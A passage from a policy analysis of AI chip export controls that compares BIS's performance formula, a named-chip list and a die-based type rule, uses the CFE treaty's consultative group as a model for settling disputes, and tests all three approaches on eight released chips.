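The length of a gap matters less than the number of chips sold during it. Monthly shipments of the A800 and H20 to China, measured in TPP, would show how much computing power buyers obtained before the rules changed. If most A800s arrived in the last three months before the change, a government that updated its rule every six months would have stopped most of them. If Nvidia shipped most of them in the first few weeks, only a rule that covered the A800 from the start would have stopped those sales.

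### Who decides a doubtful case

Under the CFE's *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group*, as published by FAS, the group's chair had to open an additional session within 15 days of any party's request, and a session normally lasted no more than four weeks. The group could therefore settle a doubtful case in about six weeks, whereas BIS took 11 months to respond to the A800.

It could do so only if no country objected, including the one whose vehicle was in dispute. According to the State Department's analysis on FAS's site, an objection had to be explicit, so a government with no interest in the vehicle could stay silent. This made routine decisions easier.

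It is hard to tell how often governments blocked a decision, because the Joint Consultative Group's proceedings were confidential unless it decided otherwise. In a statement to a review conference, the group's chair acknowledged "different views" about its role in restoring arms control in Europe (Joint Consultative Group, 2010). Russia had suspended the treaty almost three years earlier, so the group's record in that period shows little about how consensus works when all the parties want the treaty to continue.

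A single government can change its controls without anyone's consent and reverse them just as easily. On 15 January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which expanded its controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). The next day BIS (2025) revised entry 3A090 in a separate rule and gave exporters until 31 January to comply. It then had to correct the entry on 14 February, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). On 13 May BIS announced that the Commerce Department had begun to rescind the Diffusion Rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

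The quick correction in February is an argument for unilateral control, although the CFE parties could also correct a typographical error in their treaty without ratification if nobody objected. The rescission is harder to defend on grounds of speed, because companies had spent four months preparing for a rule the government then dropped.

Companies also have to work out what the government means. BIS published its guidance on Huawei's chips on the day it announced the rescission. Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that using the chips "violates export controls", while the law firm O'Melveny quotes the guidance's wording as "risks violating". Akin Gump notes that BIS published an updated press release three days later. A data-centre operator in Malaysia could ask BIS or hire a lawyer, but it had no seat in any body that could settle the question.

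American policy also changed while prosecutors were enforcing the earlier policy. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* reports that President Trump authorised Nvidia to sell chips to China despite the crackdown on smuggling. Allowing these sales while prosecuting smugglers is legally consistent, because a smuggler still has no licence. But the change shows that a chip can move from "normally refused" to "available with approval" while its capabilities stay the same.

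*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes something between these arrangements. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's executive council, which could add others. The aim is to limit how many parties must consent to changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Two governments would probably find it easier to agree than thirty. But Nvidia, AMD and Huawei are all headquartered in the United States or China. If each member had a veto, most disputed chips would come from a country that could block the decision.

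A veto does less damage when the disputed item counts until the parties agree otherwise. An unmodified MT-LB counted in this way, and so would any product with a listed die under a type rule. A chip agreement would still need another way to settle disputes over entirely new chips, such as a panel of engineers whose finding stands unless both governments reject it.

The Joint Consultative Group's records could show whether consensus is workable, if they include the date of each proposed addition, the date of the decision and any objections. If the parties listed nine out of ten new models within six months, the veto would look like a minor problem. BIS could publish comparable figures for the chips it has classified, including how many decisions it later reversed.

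### Eight chips under the three rules

The three approaches can also be compared on chips that companies have actually released. The next table covers eight of them, from five makers, and rests on these assumptions:

- The formula is the one that BIS had in force for AI chips when the product came out.
- The named list contains every chip on sale a year earlier with a TPP of at least 4,800, and covers only those exact products.
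- The third approach uses the formula in force as its definition. It also covers any product that contains the same main die as a chip on the year-old list.
- "Yes" means that the chip falls under the rule, not that a government would refuse to let anyone have it.

The TPP figures are approximate and come from published speeds. The release date is when the maker launched the chip or began selling or renting it.

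| Chip | Released | TPP | Formula in force | Year-old list of names | Definition with a type rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | May 2020 | 4,992 | No, none existed | No | No |
| Nvidia A800 | November 2022 | 4,992 | No | No | Yes, A100 die |
| Nvidia RTX 4090D | December 2023 | 4,710 | No | No | Yes, RTX 4090 die |
| Nvidia H20 | Early 2024 | 2,368 | No | No | Yes, H100 die |
| AMD MI325X | October 2024 | 20,900 | Yes | No | Yes, by definition |
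| Google TPU v6e | December 2024 | 14,700 | Yes | No | Yes, by definition |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 12,500 | Yes | No | Yes, by definition |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | January 2026 | 40,000 | Yes | No | Yes, by definition |

The named list fails every time because the test uses a list made a year before each chip's release, which would not normally include the chip. A list updated on each launch day could have covered all eight chips. The column therefore shows only that officials must constantly update a list of exact names.

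The third approach includes the formula, so it covers every chip the formula covers. The type rule adds the A800, the RTX 4090D and the H20, which are slower versions of chips that Nvidia already sold. The type rule does not cover Google's and Microsoft's chips, which had new dies.

The result for AMD depends on a timing difference of a couple of months. The MI325X uses the same kind of compute die as the MI300X, which AMD launched in December 2023. The list for the MI325X dates from October 2023, so it is too early to include that die. If AMD had released the MI325X in January 2025, the type rule would have covered it as well.

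The difficulty with the Ascend 910C is what regulators could have known. Notebookcheck says each chip contains two TSMC dies, and TechInsights had analysed the same die in October 2024. A list from early 2024 might have included the older Ascend 910B without anyone outside Huawei and its suppliers knowing for certain which die it contained. The formula covers the 910C anyway, provided the published speed is right.

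The RTX 4090D is a gaming card, so a government might not want the extra coverage. If it applied the American exemption for gaming cards to the type rule too, the table's "yes" would become "no".

These eight chips are not a representative sample. Three were included because Nvidia designed them to fall outside a formula, so the test does not show that the American formula misses half of all AI chips. The test also assumes that companies would have released the same products under different rules. If BIS had listed the A100's die in 2021, Nvidia might have designed a separate die for China, which would have cost more and taken longer but would have escaped the type rule.

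A fairer test would include every AI chip and high-end gaming card released since 2020. It would count both the harmless products each rule covered and the powerful ones it missed, with government experts classifying the products before seeing the results. Chip designers could also estimate how long it would take to develop a new die for a restricted market and how many sales would pay for it. If it took two years and several hundred million dollars in sales, a type rule would be much harder to design around than the 2022 formula, which Nvidia got around within weeks.
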